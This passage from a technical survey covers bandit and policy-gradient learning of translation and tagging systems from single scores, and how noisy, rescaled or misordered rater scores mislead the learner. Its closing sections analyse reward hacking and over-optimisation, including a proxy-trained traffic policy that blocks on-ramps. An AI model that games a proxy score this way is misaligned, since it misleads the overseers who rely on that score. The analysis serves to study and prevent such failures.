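Variance doesn't explain all of the results. In full-search translation, cross-entropy needed fewer rounds than expected loss despite its enormous variance. In chunking, the pairwise method that learned from differences in loss reached its best result sooner than expected loss, although its variance of 0.03 was three times as high. Part of the reason is that variance measures the absolute size of the noise, so a method with small gradients can have low variance without a clearer signal. The ratio of noise to gradient would be more informative. Pairwise updates are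 also rare and concentrated on outputs ranked in the wrong order, which probably matters too.

### Regret bounds for large output sets

In *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction*, Shibukawa, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) study theoretically how much worse a learner does over a whole run when it receives losses instead of correct outputs. Their linear model computes a vector of numbers from each input and converts it into an output. Because the output is discrete and therefore hard to optimise, they train the model on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. They measure performance by surrogate regret, which is the learner's total target loss minus the total surrogate loss of the best fixed linear model in hindsight.

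Earlier work had shown that surrogate regret can stay below a constant, however long the run lasts, if the learner sees the correct output after each round. If it sees only its loss (bandit feedback), surrogate regret generally has to grow, and even for two classes there is a lower bound proportional to √T over T rounds. The average regret per round still falls towards zero, but exploration keeps adding to the total.

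Like the Banditron, the paper's first algorithm sometimes draws an output uniformly at random. It computes a gradient only when its output is exactly correct, and divides that gradient by the probability of having drawn the output. Its regret is at most of order √(KT), where K is the number of possible outputs and T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, this bound is below one per round only if T is larger than K. Ranking ten items has 3,628,800 possible outputs, and translation has far more.

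The second algorithm learns from wrong outputs as well, by using the structure of the loss. Suppose the output is a ranking and the loss is the share of items in the wrong position. Each item contributes separately to the loss, so comparing losses across many random rankings reveals where each item belongs, much as a linear regression separates the effects of several variables. The algorithm does this with an estimate of the correct output from every round:

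ỹ = V⁻¹ P⁺ ŷ ⟨ŷ, Vy⟩.

Let ŷ and y be the predicted and correct outputs written as vectors, and let V be a known matrix that describes the loss. The learner subtracts known terms from the loss it receives to get the number ⟨ŷ, Vy⟩, then multiplies this number by V⁻¹P⁺ŷ to estimate y. P is the average of ŷŷᵀ over the outputs the learner might draw, and P⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, a generalized inverse that exists even when P has no ordinary inverse. Averaged over those draws, P⁺ŷŷᵀ leaves Vy unchanged, and V⁻¹ turns Vy back into y. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and the algorithm can use it in the gradient in place of y.

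The regret is then at most of order T^(2/3), with no direct dependence on K. This grows faster with T than √T, but the factor for ranking m items falls from √(m!) to m^(5/3). For ten items, it falls from about 1,900 to 46. Over a million rounds, again leaving out constants, the first bound is 1.9 per round, which is useless because the loss can't exceed one, and the second is 0.46.

The paper also covers feedback that arrives late, as user ratings often do. With a delay of D rounds, the two bounds grow by factors of √D and D^(1/3), so making the delay eight times longer doubles the second bound. The conference version by Shibukawa and colleagues extends the analysis to variable delays.

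These results still assume that the learner receives the exact target loss that the regret measures, and the second algorithm also has to know the form of that loss. The results don't apply readily to translation, because BLEU isn't a sum of separate contributions from words, and uniform exploration doesn't work for sentences. The experiments cover only single-label classification. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the first algorithm had the lowest error of the methods tested, but K is only ten there.

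The follow-up paper *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (Sakaue, Bao and Cao, 2025) covers tasks that change over time. If all the labels in a two-class problem flip halfway through, no fixed model does well on both halves, so a learner can have small regret against the best fixed model and still do badly. The paper therefore compares the learner with a sequence of models that may change, and its bound on the total target loss increases with how much those models change. It assumes that the learner sees the correct output after every round, and leaves open the case of changing tasks with bandit feedback.

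*The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (2026) drops the exact-score assumption for ordinary contextual bandits. It distinguishes the quantity the learner observes from the outcome it should optimise, and analyses when the learner should also obtain the outcome itself. Its setting does not include structured outputs.

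## Making one score go further: baselines, critics and credit for single decisions

When each output gets only a single score, the updates are noisy and the learner can't tell which word was wrong. In the three-output example, the learner has to average nearly 20 updates to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient. If "Heavy storm over the capital" scores 0.53, the policy gradient gives all five words the same weight, including "storm".

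The second difficulty makes the first one worse in long outputs. Suppose the score of a 20-word sentence were the average of 20 independent word qualities, all equally variable. For any one word, the other 19 would account for 95% of the variation in the score, so the word's update would mostly reflect their quality. Good words still appear more often in high-scoring sentences, so the learner can eventually find them, but it needs many sentences.

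### Subtracting an expected score

A baseline b is a number that the learner subtracts from the score before updating, which gives (r(x,y) − b) ∇log p(y|x). On average, the subtracted part is

b Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) = b Σ ∇p(y|x) = b ∇ Σ p(y|x) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one, and a constant has no gradient. The average update therefore stays the same. This holds only if b doesn't depend on the output drawn. It may depend on the input, on earlier scores or, in a model that writes word by word, on the words already written.

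In the three-output example, the expected score is 0.46. With this as the baseline, the possible updates are as follows.

| Output drawn | Probability | Score minus baseline | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.024 | +0.018 | +0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.24 | −0.144 | +0.168 | −0.024 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.36 | +0.216 | +0.108 | −0.324 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | | −0.036 | +0.072 | −0.036 |

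The average update is the same as before, but every draw now raises B, the best output, whereas seven draws in ten lowered it without the baseline. The total variance of the update, which is its average squared distance from the true gradient, falls by a factor of six, from about 0.145 to 0.024. Averaging about three updates now estimates the gradient as accurately as averaging nearly 20 did before.

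The baseline doesn't have to be exact. The best constant for this example, 0.473, reduces the variance only from 0.0240 to 0.0239. But a poor baseline can give a higher variance than having none. Minimising one minus the score, for example, is equivalent to using a baseline of 1, which gives a variance of 0.174.

### A running average in neural translation

The learner's expected score is unknown, so the simplest baseline is the average of the scores received so far. Using a baseline is a form of control variate, a statistical technique that reduces the noise in an estimate by subtracting a random quantity that has a known average and is correlated with the estimate.

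Kreutzer and colleagues tested the running-average baseline in their 2017 adaptation experiments. On news commentary, the system that built its translations from word fragments gained 2.89 BLEU without the baseline and 4.08 with it. On TED talks, the gain rose from 4.18 to 5.89, the best result in the paper. Each figure is the average of two runs.

The main benefit of the running average was a better final system. One likely reason is that this baseline lets the learner move away from bad translations. Without it, every score is positive or zero, so the learner takes a small step towards even a poor translation. The running average did not consistently speed up learning. On news, the system reached its best result after 755,000 sampled translations with the running average and 543,000 without it. On TED, it took 742,000 with the running average and 831,000 without it.

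Kreutzer and colleagues also tried a more elaborate control variate, which estimates a separate coefficient for every entry of the gradient. It gained 3.00 on news and 4.16 on TED, almost the same as with no baseline.

Learning from scores also preserved most of the system's quality on its old domain, parliamentary proceedings. BLEU on the proceedings fell from 31.81 to 29.88 after adaptation to news with scores, and to 27.14 after adaptation with reference translations. Part of the difference is because the score-trained system improved less on news. But for each point gained on news, it lost about 0.5 points on the proceedings, compared with about 0.8 for the system trained on references.

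### A critic that scores unfinished translations

A running average is the same for an easy sentence as for a hard one, and it treats every word in a sentence alike. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a critic, a second translation network that reads the source sentence and the words written so far and predicts the final score. They call this prediction V. In each round, the learner samples a translation ŷ, receives its score R(ŷ), and then takes two steps:

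1. Update the translation model in the direction Σ (R(ŷ) − V(ŷ_<t)) ∇log p(ŷ_t | ŷ_<t, x), where the sum runs over the words ŷ_t, and ŷ_<t stands for the words before ŷ_t.
2. Update the critic to reduce Σ (V(ŷ_<t) − R(ŷ))², its squared error at every position.

Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.50 before the first word. The first word is a mistake, so the prediction drops to 0.30 and stays there, and the finished translation scores 0.35. The first word then gets a weight of −0.15, and each later word gets +0.05 because the final score is slightly higher than the critic predicted after the mistake. With a running average of 0.50 as the baseline instead, every word would have had a weight of −0.15.

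The baseline V(ŷ_<t) doesn't depend on the word at position t, so even a badly wrong critic doesn't change the average update, though it makes the updates noisier. The method still doesn't isolate the effect of each word, because the first word's weight also depends on how well the later words turned out.

A critic could instead predict a separate value, called Q, for every possible next word, which would let the learner update the probabilities of words it did not sample. Nguyen and colleagues tried this first, adapting a 2017 method by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, but couldn't get reasonable results. During training, Bahdanau's critic had access to the reference translation and a reward after every word, neither of which is available under bandit feedback.

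Predicting Q also introduces bias, because the predictions replace the real score instead of only being subtracted from it. The critic has little evidence about words the policy rarely chooses, and often overestimates their value. V is an average over possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, so an error on a rare word hardly affects it. A critic for V also has fewer parameters to learn, because it needs only one output instead of one for each word in the vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues found that their algorithm could improve translation systems with both exact and distorted scores.

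### Changing one decision at a time

Learning to search assigns credit by experiment. When correct outputs are available, the algorithm of Chang and colleagues tries every possible action at the chosen step, rather than one random action, then completes each version and compares the losses. All the versions share the same beginning, so any difference in loss comes from the action and what follows it.

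If an existing system writes the beginning of each output, the learner never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If that system always writes the ending and is poor, the learner misjudges which actions work with its own later choices. Chang and colleagues therefore use the learned policy for the beginning and choose at random between the learned policy and the existing system for the ending. Their guarantee covers a mixture of two comparisons, one with the existing system and one with versions of the learned policy that change a single decision. The learner can improve on a poor existing system, though it may stop at a policy that could be improved only by changing several decisions at once.

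Under bandit feedback, the learner can complete only one version of the output and observe only that version's loss. To estimate the loss of every action, it can divide the observed loss by the probability of the action it tried and assign zero to the others. These estimates are right on average but extremely noisy. *Structured Prediction via Learning to Search under Bandit Feedback* (Sharaf and Daumé, 2017) illustrates this with part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags per word. If a tag leads to a loss of 2 and the learner explores uniformly, the tag's estimated loss is 90 once in 45 tries and zero otherwise. The average is 2, but the standard deviation is about 13.

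To remedy this, they train a predictor to estimate the losses of the untried actions, which requires a user to mark each word as right or wrong. The table compares the two methods on three tasks, using the best exploration strategy for the method with word marks. Each figure is an average over a single pass through the data, so it includes the mistakes made while learning.

| | Tagging (accuracy, %) | Parsing (correct links, %) | Chunking (F1, %) |
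|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting system, no learning | 47.2 | 44.2 | 74.7 |
| One loss per sentence | 2.3 | 18.6 | 31.8 |
| Loss plus right-or-wrong marks | 89.6 | 57.2 | 90.9 |
| Correct outputs | 96.5 | 90.6 | 95.3 |

With only one loss per sentence, the method ruined systems that had been working. For comparison, tagging every word as a singular noun would have scored about 14%. Sharaf and Daumé conclude that good results require detailed feedback. This is too broad, because the 2016 chunker by Sokolov and colleagues came close to supervised training with single scores. However, it needed millions of rounds, while Sharaf and Daumé had only 8,500 chunking sentences and used each one once. Detailed feedback probably matters most when there are few rounds.

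*Residual Loss Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Sharaf, 2018) does not use the marks. The learner predicts a loss for each decision and trains those predictions to add up to the one loss it receives. If the total loss is 2 and the predictions for all the other decisions sum to 1.2, the learner assigns the remaining 0.8 to the decision it changed, so any error in that sum carries over to the 0.8.

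### The 2017 translation competition

The 2017 competition on translating Amazon product descriptions tested several of these methods. Sokolov and colleagues let teams tune their systems with repeated passes through a development stream of 40,000 sentences, then gave them one pass through the main stream. About half the data came from English descriptions that had been translated into German. The systems had to translate the German back into English, so the "reference" was the original description, which was sometimes poorly written.

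The entries included older statistical systems and neural ones, some trained with the policy gradient. A team from the French laboratory LIMSI trained a model to predict scores and used a bandit algorithm to choose between an adapted system and the original for each sentence. Not every team finished the stream. The table gives average scores per sentence for some of the completed runs, calculated from the published totals.

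| System | Learned from scores? | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| German source copied unchanged | No | 0.050 |
| Neural, whole words | Yes | 0.089 |
| Winner of the 2016 news translation task | No | 0.108 |
| Neural, word fragments, running average | Yes | 0.164 |
| Neural, word fragments | No | 0.171 |
| Statistical, best learning version | Yes | 0.174 |
| Statistical | No | 0.177 |
| Neural, word fragments, no baseline | Yes | 0.183 |
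| Maryland, selected training data | No | 0.191 |
| Neural, trained on the hidden references | No | 0.601 |

The best learner improved on its own starting system by only 0.012. The system trained on references scored far higher, at 0.601, but that is too high a standard because it had already seen the references used to score it. All three statistical learners scored lower than the same kind of system without learning. The totals include losses from exploration, which 1.3 million sentences were not enough to recover.

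The running average also lowered the score here, although it had clearly helped in the experiments of Kreutzer and colleagues. The competition results give one run per system and no measure of variation between runs, so the difference could be partly chance. The training schedule may also have suited one version better. From sentence 700,000 onwards, the neural learners reduced their randomness and their learning rate. According to the published formula, the randomness setting fell below 1% of its original value within 500 sentences, so these systems must have explored and learned very little for the remaining 46% of the stream.

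On the test sentences repeated throughout the stream, the learners caught up with systems that did not learn when measured by average sentence-level BLEU. They never caught up on BLEU calculated over the whole test set, the usual measure in translation research, and this measure sometimes fell while the sentence average was rising. Sokolov and colleagues argue that the sentence average is the right test because the learners were optimising it. But both measures are supposed to reflect translation quality, so it mattered which version of BLEU the learner received, even with noise-free scores.

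For its winning entry, the Maryland team trained on the part of its general training text that was most similar to German product descriptions, rather than learning from the scores (Sharaf, Feng and colleagues, 2017, *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*). The best selection raised BLEU from 18.65 to 20.13, and the product descriptions it used had no translations or scores. A company usually has such text before it collects any ratings.

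The team also entered the actor-critic algorithm. Sampling translations instead of choosing the most likely words initially lowered quality by about 3 BLEU points, and the learner needed about 40,000 development sentences to recover. It might have recovered more slowly if Sharaf and colleagues had not already trained its critic on 320,000 scored translations of development sentences. On the main stream, a bug in the code that batched the scores caused some sentences to be submitted in the wrong order. Scores dropped to nearly zero at some points, and the team could not complete the evaluation.

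### Can translations improve without an informative score?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the score caused the gains at all. They continued training a German–English system with the policy gradient, and its BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced the score with a constant of 1 for every translation, BLEU rose to 30.72.

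A constant score contains no information, and the average update is zero. But each individual update makes the learner more likely to sample the same words again. The words that were already most probable tend to gain probability, so the distribution becomes sharper. Choshen and colleagues suspect that this sharpening improves BLEU regardless of what the score measures.

They also simulated choosing a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715. The best word scored 2, the ten words that were initially most likely scored 1, and all others scored zero. The best word became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely moved even after a million steps. In the real translation system, when the correct word wasn't the first choice, it was in fourth place or lower about half the time. The simulation is harsher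 than real training in one respect, because it treats one choice in isolation, while a translation model can apply what it learns from one sentence to another.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied that the first experiment had left the system little to learn, because its scores came from data it had already trained on. They compared this case with one in which a system trained on general text had to adapt to TED talks. The table gives BLEU on the TED test set and the relative increase in the average probability of the most likely word.

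| Training on TED talks | BLEU | Increase in top word's probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20.35 | – |
| Constant score | 20.35 | 115% |
| The system's own translations | 20.35 | 99% |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 22.62 | 89% |
| Policy gradient, running average | 24.53 | 95% |
| Five scored translations per sentence | 27.08 | 104% |
| Reference translations | 29.38 | 25% |

A constant score sharpened the distribution the most, but the table shows no gain from it. It made the translations worse at the original learning rate, so the table presumably gives the starting system's result. At a tenth of that rate, it gained 0.09 points. Real scores gained 2.27 points, and adding a running average raised the gain to 4.18. Sharpening therefore can't explain the improvement in this experiment.

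When the system had already trained on TED talks, no method gained much more than half a point. Choshen and colleagues are right to distrust gains this small, because in Kreutzer and Riezler's cost experiment, training on the system's own translations also added about half a point without any feedback. A study that reports a gain of this size should repeat the training with a constant score before attributing the gain to feedback. Gains of four or five points on a new subject are much more convincing.

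In both papers, the value of exploration depends on the starting system. Kiegeland and Kreutzer raised BLEU on TED talks from 22.62 to 23.82 by making the sampling less random. A system that is weak on a subject produces too many poor translations when it explores widely.

### Several scored outputs per input

Minimum risk training, the most successful method in that table that used no references, scores five translations of each sentence. It rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so one translation's share can rise only if another's falls. This has much the same effect as subtracting a baseline. Choshen and colleagues proved that the method doesn't maximise the expected score in general. In their counterexample, it settles at a parameter value of about 0.295 instead of the optimal 0.25, which lowers the expected score by only 0.002.

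Language-model training has moved in the same direction. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues sample k responses to each prompt and use the average score of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each response. This leave-one-out baseline adapts to the difficulty of the prompt, and it introduces no bias because it doesn't depend on the response being scored. They found that this simple method did better than proximal policy optimisation, then the standard method, which also trains a critic.

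*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, which subtracts the average score of the whole group, including the response itself. Including it is harmless, because it only multiplies each update by (k − 1)/k compared with leaving it out. If the scores of four responses are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first response gets a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. Neither method needs a critic, but under the strict protocol, with one scored output per input, the learner still needs a running average or a critic.

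Two other features of the group method change what the learner optimises. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends removing both:

- **Division by the length of the response.** Each word in a wrong answer of 1,000 words gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 words. This favours long wrong answers over short ones.
- **Division by the standard deviation of the group's scores.** With 64 responses marked right or wrong, this standard deviation is 0.5 if half are right and 0.124 if only one is. The division therefore gives the second prompt four times as much extra weight as the first. Prompts that the model nearly always solves get the same boost.

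The second correction slows early improvement on hard problems relative to easier ones. In a two-outcome model like the one Rad and colleagues used, removing the division raises the exponent of p(1−p) in the rate of improvement from 3/2 to 2. Improvement on a problem solved 1% of the time is then initially 83 times slower than on one solved 10% of the time, compared with 27 times slower when the division is kept.

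If all the responses in a group get the same score, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the updates informative, but it requires generating and scoring responses that are then discarded.

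## Which errors in the score matter: noise, rescaling, distortion and wrong order

The algorithms described so far assume that the observed score is exactly the target score. Nguyen and colleagues gave four reasons why this is unrealistic when users supply the scores:

- The quality that matters, such as an expert's opinion, may correlate only imperfectly with the measure on which the starting system was trained.
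- People often give coarse scores, such as a thumbs up or down.
- Different raters give the same output different scores.
- Raters can be skewed. For example, one rater may think every output is poor.

The first reason concerns the system's earlier training, and the other three are errors in the observed score. The most dangerous kind of error gives a bad output a higher average score than a good one, as when a rater prefers fluent mistranslations to clumsy but correct translations. None of the other three errors does this on its own.

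Let r(x,y) be the target score for output y given input x, and let s̄(x,y) be the average score y would get if many raters scored it. The policy gradient multiplies ∇log p(y|x) by the score received, so its average update is Σ p(y|x) s̄(x,y) ∇log p(y|x), which is the gradient of the expected value of s̄. The learner therefore maximises s̄ regardless of r, and the effect of an error depends mainly on how s̄ relates to r.

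### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose s = r + ε, where the error ε averages to zero for every input and output. Then s̄ equals r and the average update is correct, but individual updates become noisier. The squared length of an update contains (r + ε)² = r² + 2rε + ε². The middle term averages to zero, and the last averages to the variance of the score, so the total variance of the update grows by

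E[ Var(s|x,y) · ‖∇log p(y|x)‖² ].

In the three-output example, the average squared length of ∇log p is 0.54. If raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, they add about 0.09 × 0.54 ≈ 0.049 to the variance of the update. A standard deviation of 0.3 is realistic, since scores for a middling translation spread about that widely in the crowd ratings that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

With the expected score as a baseline and no rater noise, the variance of the update is 0.024, and averaging about three updates reduces the noise to the size of the gradient. Rater noise raises the variance to 0.073, which requires averaging about nine updates. A better baseline can't remove this noise, because a baseline subtracts only the predictable part of the score. Having several people rate each output reduces the noise but requires more ratings.

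The errors must average to zero for each output, not just over the whole dataset. If a rater overrates long translations by 0.1 and underrates short ones by 0.1, the errors may cancel overall, but the system still learns to write longer translations. The ends of a scale cause a similar problem. If a translation deserves 0.95 and raters are equally likely to be 0.2 too high or too low, the high ratings are capped at 1, so the average rating is 0.875.

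Whether disagreement counts as noise also depends on the target. Nguyen and colleagues note that their raters respond randomly, and define the reward as the expected response. If the target is the average opinion of the raters, their deviations from it average to zero by definition. If the target is expert opinion and the raters are not experts, any mistake non-experts tend to share remains in s̄.

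### Rescaling and constant error rates

Suppose the average score is s̄ = a·r + b, with a above zero. The constant b doesn't change the average update, just as subtracting a baseline doesn't. The average update is then a∇J, which has the right direction but a different length. A rater who uses only half the scale has a = 0.5. Doubling the learning rate makes up for this but also doubles the noise in the update. If the rater's random errors haven't shrunk along with the scale, the learner needs about four times as many ratings to average them out.

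Right-or-wrong marks with constant error rates belong here too. Let r be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, let f be the probability of accepting a wrong output (the false-positive rate), and let m be the probability of rejecting a correct one (the false-negative rate). A correct output gets a mark of 1 with probability 1 − m, and a wrong output with probability f. Therefore

s̄ = f + (1 − f − m) r,

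which is a linear rescaling with a = 1 − f − m. If f is 0.1 and m is 0.3, a is 0.6 and the average update still points in the right direction. If f and m add up to one, the mark is unrelated to correctness and the learner gains nothing from it. If they add up to more than one, a is negative and the system learns to produce wrong outputs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) corrects for such errors by replacing each observed reward with a surrogate that equals the true reward on average. For marks of 1 and 0, the surrogate is (s − f)/(1 − f − m). With the rates above, an accepted output scores 1.5 and a rejected one −0.17. A correct output averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and a wrong one averages zero.

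The correction increases variance, which grows without limit as f + m approaches one. For Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, Wang and colleagues show that the bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f − m)², which is 2.8 for the rates above.

With one score per output, the surrogate only shifts and rescales the score, so it gives a policy-gradient learner nothing that a baseline and a suitable learning rate wouldn't. The surrogate matters more when a reward arrives at every step, because a constant error then encourages the learner to make the episode longer. This may partly explain why the surrogate raised average scores on five Atari games by 85% at an error rate of 10%.

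The factor a can also depend on the input, for example because business users rate more cautiously than people who translate chat messages. The learner then maximises the average of a(x)r(x,y). If the model can improve each input separately, the best outputs stay the same and only the speeds differ. If inputs compete, the result can change. Suppose a system has to choose one style for everything, and both kinds of text are equally common:

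- A formal style scores 0.8 on business emails and 0.5 on chats, for an average of 0.65.
- An informal style scores 0.5 on emails and 0.7 on chats, for an average of 0.60.

The formal style is better because its advantage of 0.3 on emails is larger than the informal style's advantage of 0.2 on chats. But if business users compress their scores by half, the formal style's advantage shrinks to 0.15, and the learner picks the informal style even though every rater ranks the outputs correctly.

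Error rates that depend on the output are worse than constant ones. If a checker accepts 60% of confident wrong answers but only 50% of correct answers in an unusual format, the wrong answers have the higher average score. The formula 1 − f − m then describes neither group, and the overall error rate can still look acceptable. Wang and colleagues' main analysis assumes that error rates do not vary with the output.

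### Distortion that keeps the order

A rater can rank every output correctly and still use the scale unevenly. The best output for an input still gets the highest score if each output has a fixed quality, but if quality varies, averaging the distorted scores can favour the wrong choice.

For example, the German word "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock. A system that can't tell which meaning is intended could print both words, which always has a quality of 0.5, or just "castle", which has a quality of 0.9 when right and 0.2 when wrong. If both meanings are equally common, printing "castle" is better because its quality averages 0.55. But if a lenient rater reports the square root of the quality, printing both words gets a rating of 0.707, while printing "castle" averages (0.949 + 0.447)/2 = 0.698, so the system will learn to print both words.

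Lenient raters of this kind favour consistency because they raise low scores more than high ones. Harsh raters can favour gambles. If printing both words were worth 0.6, it would be better than the gamble, but a rater who squares the quality would give it 0.36 and the gamble an average of 0.425.

Rounding distorts a score by giving a range of values the same result. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rounding rule, a scale with steps of 0.2 turns both 0.31 and 0.49 into 0.4. If all the outputs a system is likely to produce fall into the same step, the average update is zero and the system can't improve, even if better outputs exist. But an improvement from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the rounded score by a full step. Rounding can therefore encourage a system to get outputs just over a boundary and neglect the rest.

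Noise can correct the rounding error if it enters before the rounding. Suppose a rater's impression of the 0.31 translation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.21 and 0.41. It falls below the boundary of 0.3 in 45% of cases, which gives a score of 0.2, and above it in 55%, which gives 0.4. The average score is 0.31, the true quality. The same calculation for 0.49 gives 0.49. Random error spread evenly over the width of one step removes the rounding error on average, except near the ends of the scale. Thumbs up and down from many slightly inconsistent people can therefore reveal small differences in quality that one perfectly consistent rater would hide, although the noise gives the learner a signal with higher variance. Noise added after the rounding doesn't help, because the rounding has already removed the difference.

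### Wrong order

In the running example, outputs A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and target scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose raters give C a score of 0.8 instead of 0.1, perhaps because it is fluent but wrong. The expected observed score is then 0.53, and the gradients are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient of the target score | −0.036 | +0.072 | −0.036 |
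| Gradient of the observed score | −0.078 | +0.051 | +0.027 |

The inner product of the two rows is 0.0055, and the angle between them is about 50 degrees. Because the product is positive, small steps along the observed gradient also raise the target score, even though they make C more likely. At first, most of the change comes from replacing A with B, which raises both scores.

This doesn't last. The next table shows the policy over time when it is trained with exact gradients and very small steps. Time is in multiples of how long the policy takes to reach the highest target score.

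| Time | A | B | C | Observed score | Target score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The observed score rises throughout, while the target score rises, peaks and then falls far below its starting value, a pattern called over-optimisation. At that peak, the gradients of the two scores are at right angles. Anyone who watched only the observed score would see nothing wrong, and a short trial with expert ratings would suggest the feedback worked.

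The convergence theorem that Sokolov and colleagues use requires the average update to make an angle of at most 90 degrees with the true gradient in every round. Zero-mean noise with finite variance and positive linear rescaling meet this condition, so the theorem's guarantee for the target score still holds. When the score overrates C, the condition holds at the start but fails after the peak. The theorem still guarantees convergence to a critical point of the observed score, but that point may be very bad by the target score.

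With a biased score, learning can end where the target score could still improve, even if the angle between the average update and the target gradient never exceeds 90 degrees. This is because the average update can become zero, or perpendicular to the target gradient, before that gradient reaches zero.

Errors that change the order of rewards can sometimes be corrected. For more than two reward levels, Wang and colleagues describe the errors with a confusion matrix, which lists how often each true level appears as each observed level. If the matrix is known and has an inverse, multiplying the list of reward values by that inverse gives unbiased surrogate rewards, even when the errors have changed the order. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends this error model to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals,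 and notes that such errors can change which policy is best.

This works only if the error depends on the true quality alone. If raters overrate fluent mistranslations but not clumsy ones of the same quality, relabelling the scores cannot separate the error from the true quality. Wang and colleagues also cite Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that any learner can be misled if nothing is assumed about how the rewards are corrupted.

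### Which scores can never mislead a learner

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy in place of the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank any two policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

They prove that if all randomised policies are allowed, and neither reward function is constant, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. In bandit structured prediction, the expected score is a weighted sum of output scores with the policy's probabilities as weights. Identical rankings then require

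s̄(x,y) = a·r(x,y) + b(x),

with the same positive a for every input. The offset b can vary between inputs but the scale can't, which is why the cautious business users could mislead the learner. Noise around a rescaled score of this form is therefore the only kind of error that is safe for every policy.

A score that puts individual outputs in the right order can still rank policies wrongly, because a policy that samples can mix outputs. Always producing A is worth 0.4, while producing B 55% of the time and C 45% of the time is worth 0.43 on average. Under the lenient square-root rater, A scores 0.632 and the mixture averages 0.602, so A gets the higher observed score even though the mixture is worth more.

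The result is less restrictive for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never randomise. Skalse and colleagues show that such sets always allow proxies that are safe without being equivalent to the true reward. In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and a proxy that assigns every room the same value is safe. If the third room is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two, but the proxy gives cleaning the other two a higher score.

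A hackable score could lead training astray, but it won't necessarily do so. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since a score can count as hackable because of a pair of policies that training would never visit. Their main theorem also concerns sets of policies that fill some region of the space of all policies. A translation model has far fewer parameters than possible outputs, so its policies don't fill such a region. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to it, though its score may still be hackable.

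### What a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a weaker definition that starts from an existing base policy. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if fully optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that the rewards its method repairs are not hackable.

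This definition fits the way people choose proxies. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short journey times, and under normal driving the two are correlated. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive.

For a base policy π₀ and a new policy π, they prove that

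(J_r(π) − J_r(π₀))/σ_r ≥ (1/ρ) [ (J_s(π) − J_s(π₀))/σ_s − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

J_r and J_s are the expected target and observed scores. Under the base policy π₀, the two scores have standard deviations σ_r and σ_s and correlation ρ. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from π₀, and for a single input it equals Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1. The guarantee improves as the observed score rises and worsens as the policy moves away from the outputs on which the correlation was measured.

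With C overrated at 0.8, the correlation in the running example is only 0.25, but the bound can still guarantee some improvement. If the policy drops A and produces B 69% of the time and C 31% of the time, χ² is 1.55 and the bound guarantees a target score of at least 0.49, up from 0.46. The actual target score is 0.51. If the policy produces only C, χ² is 9 and the bound allows a large loss, which does occur.

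The bound suggests training on the observed score minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Language-model training usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new policy's outputs, the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. If the new policy always produces an output that used to have a one-in-a-million probability, the KL divergence is only 13.8, while √χ² is about 1,000. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the target score, either penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The best χ² result was slightly higher than the best KL result, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

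A designer can't calculate ρ without target scores for some of the base policy's outputs. The bound can also be negative for policies that would be improvements. In the running example, it fails to certify the best policy, which produces only B.

### Correct order can still teach slowly

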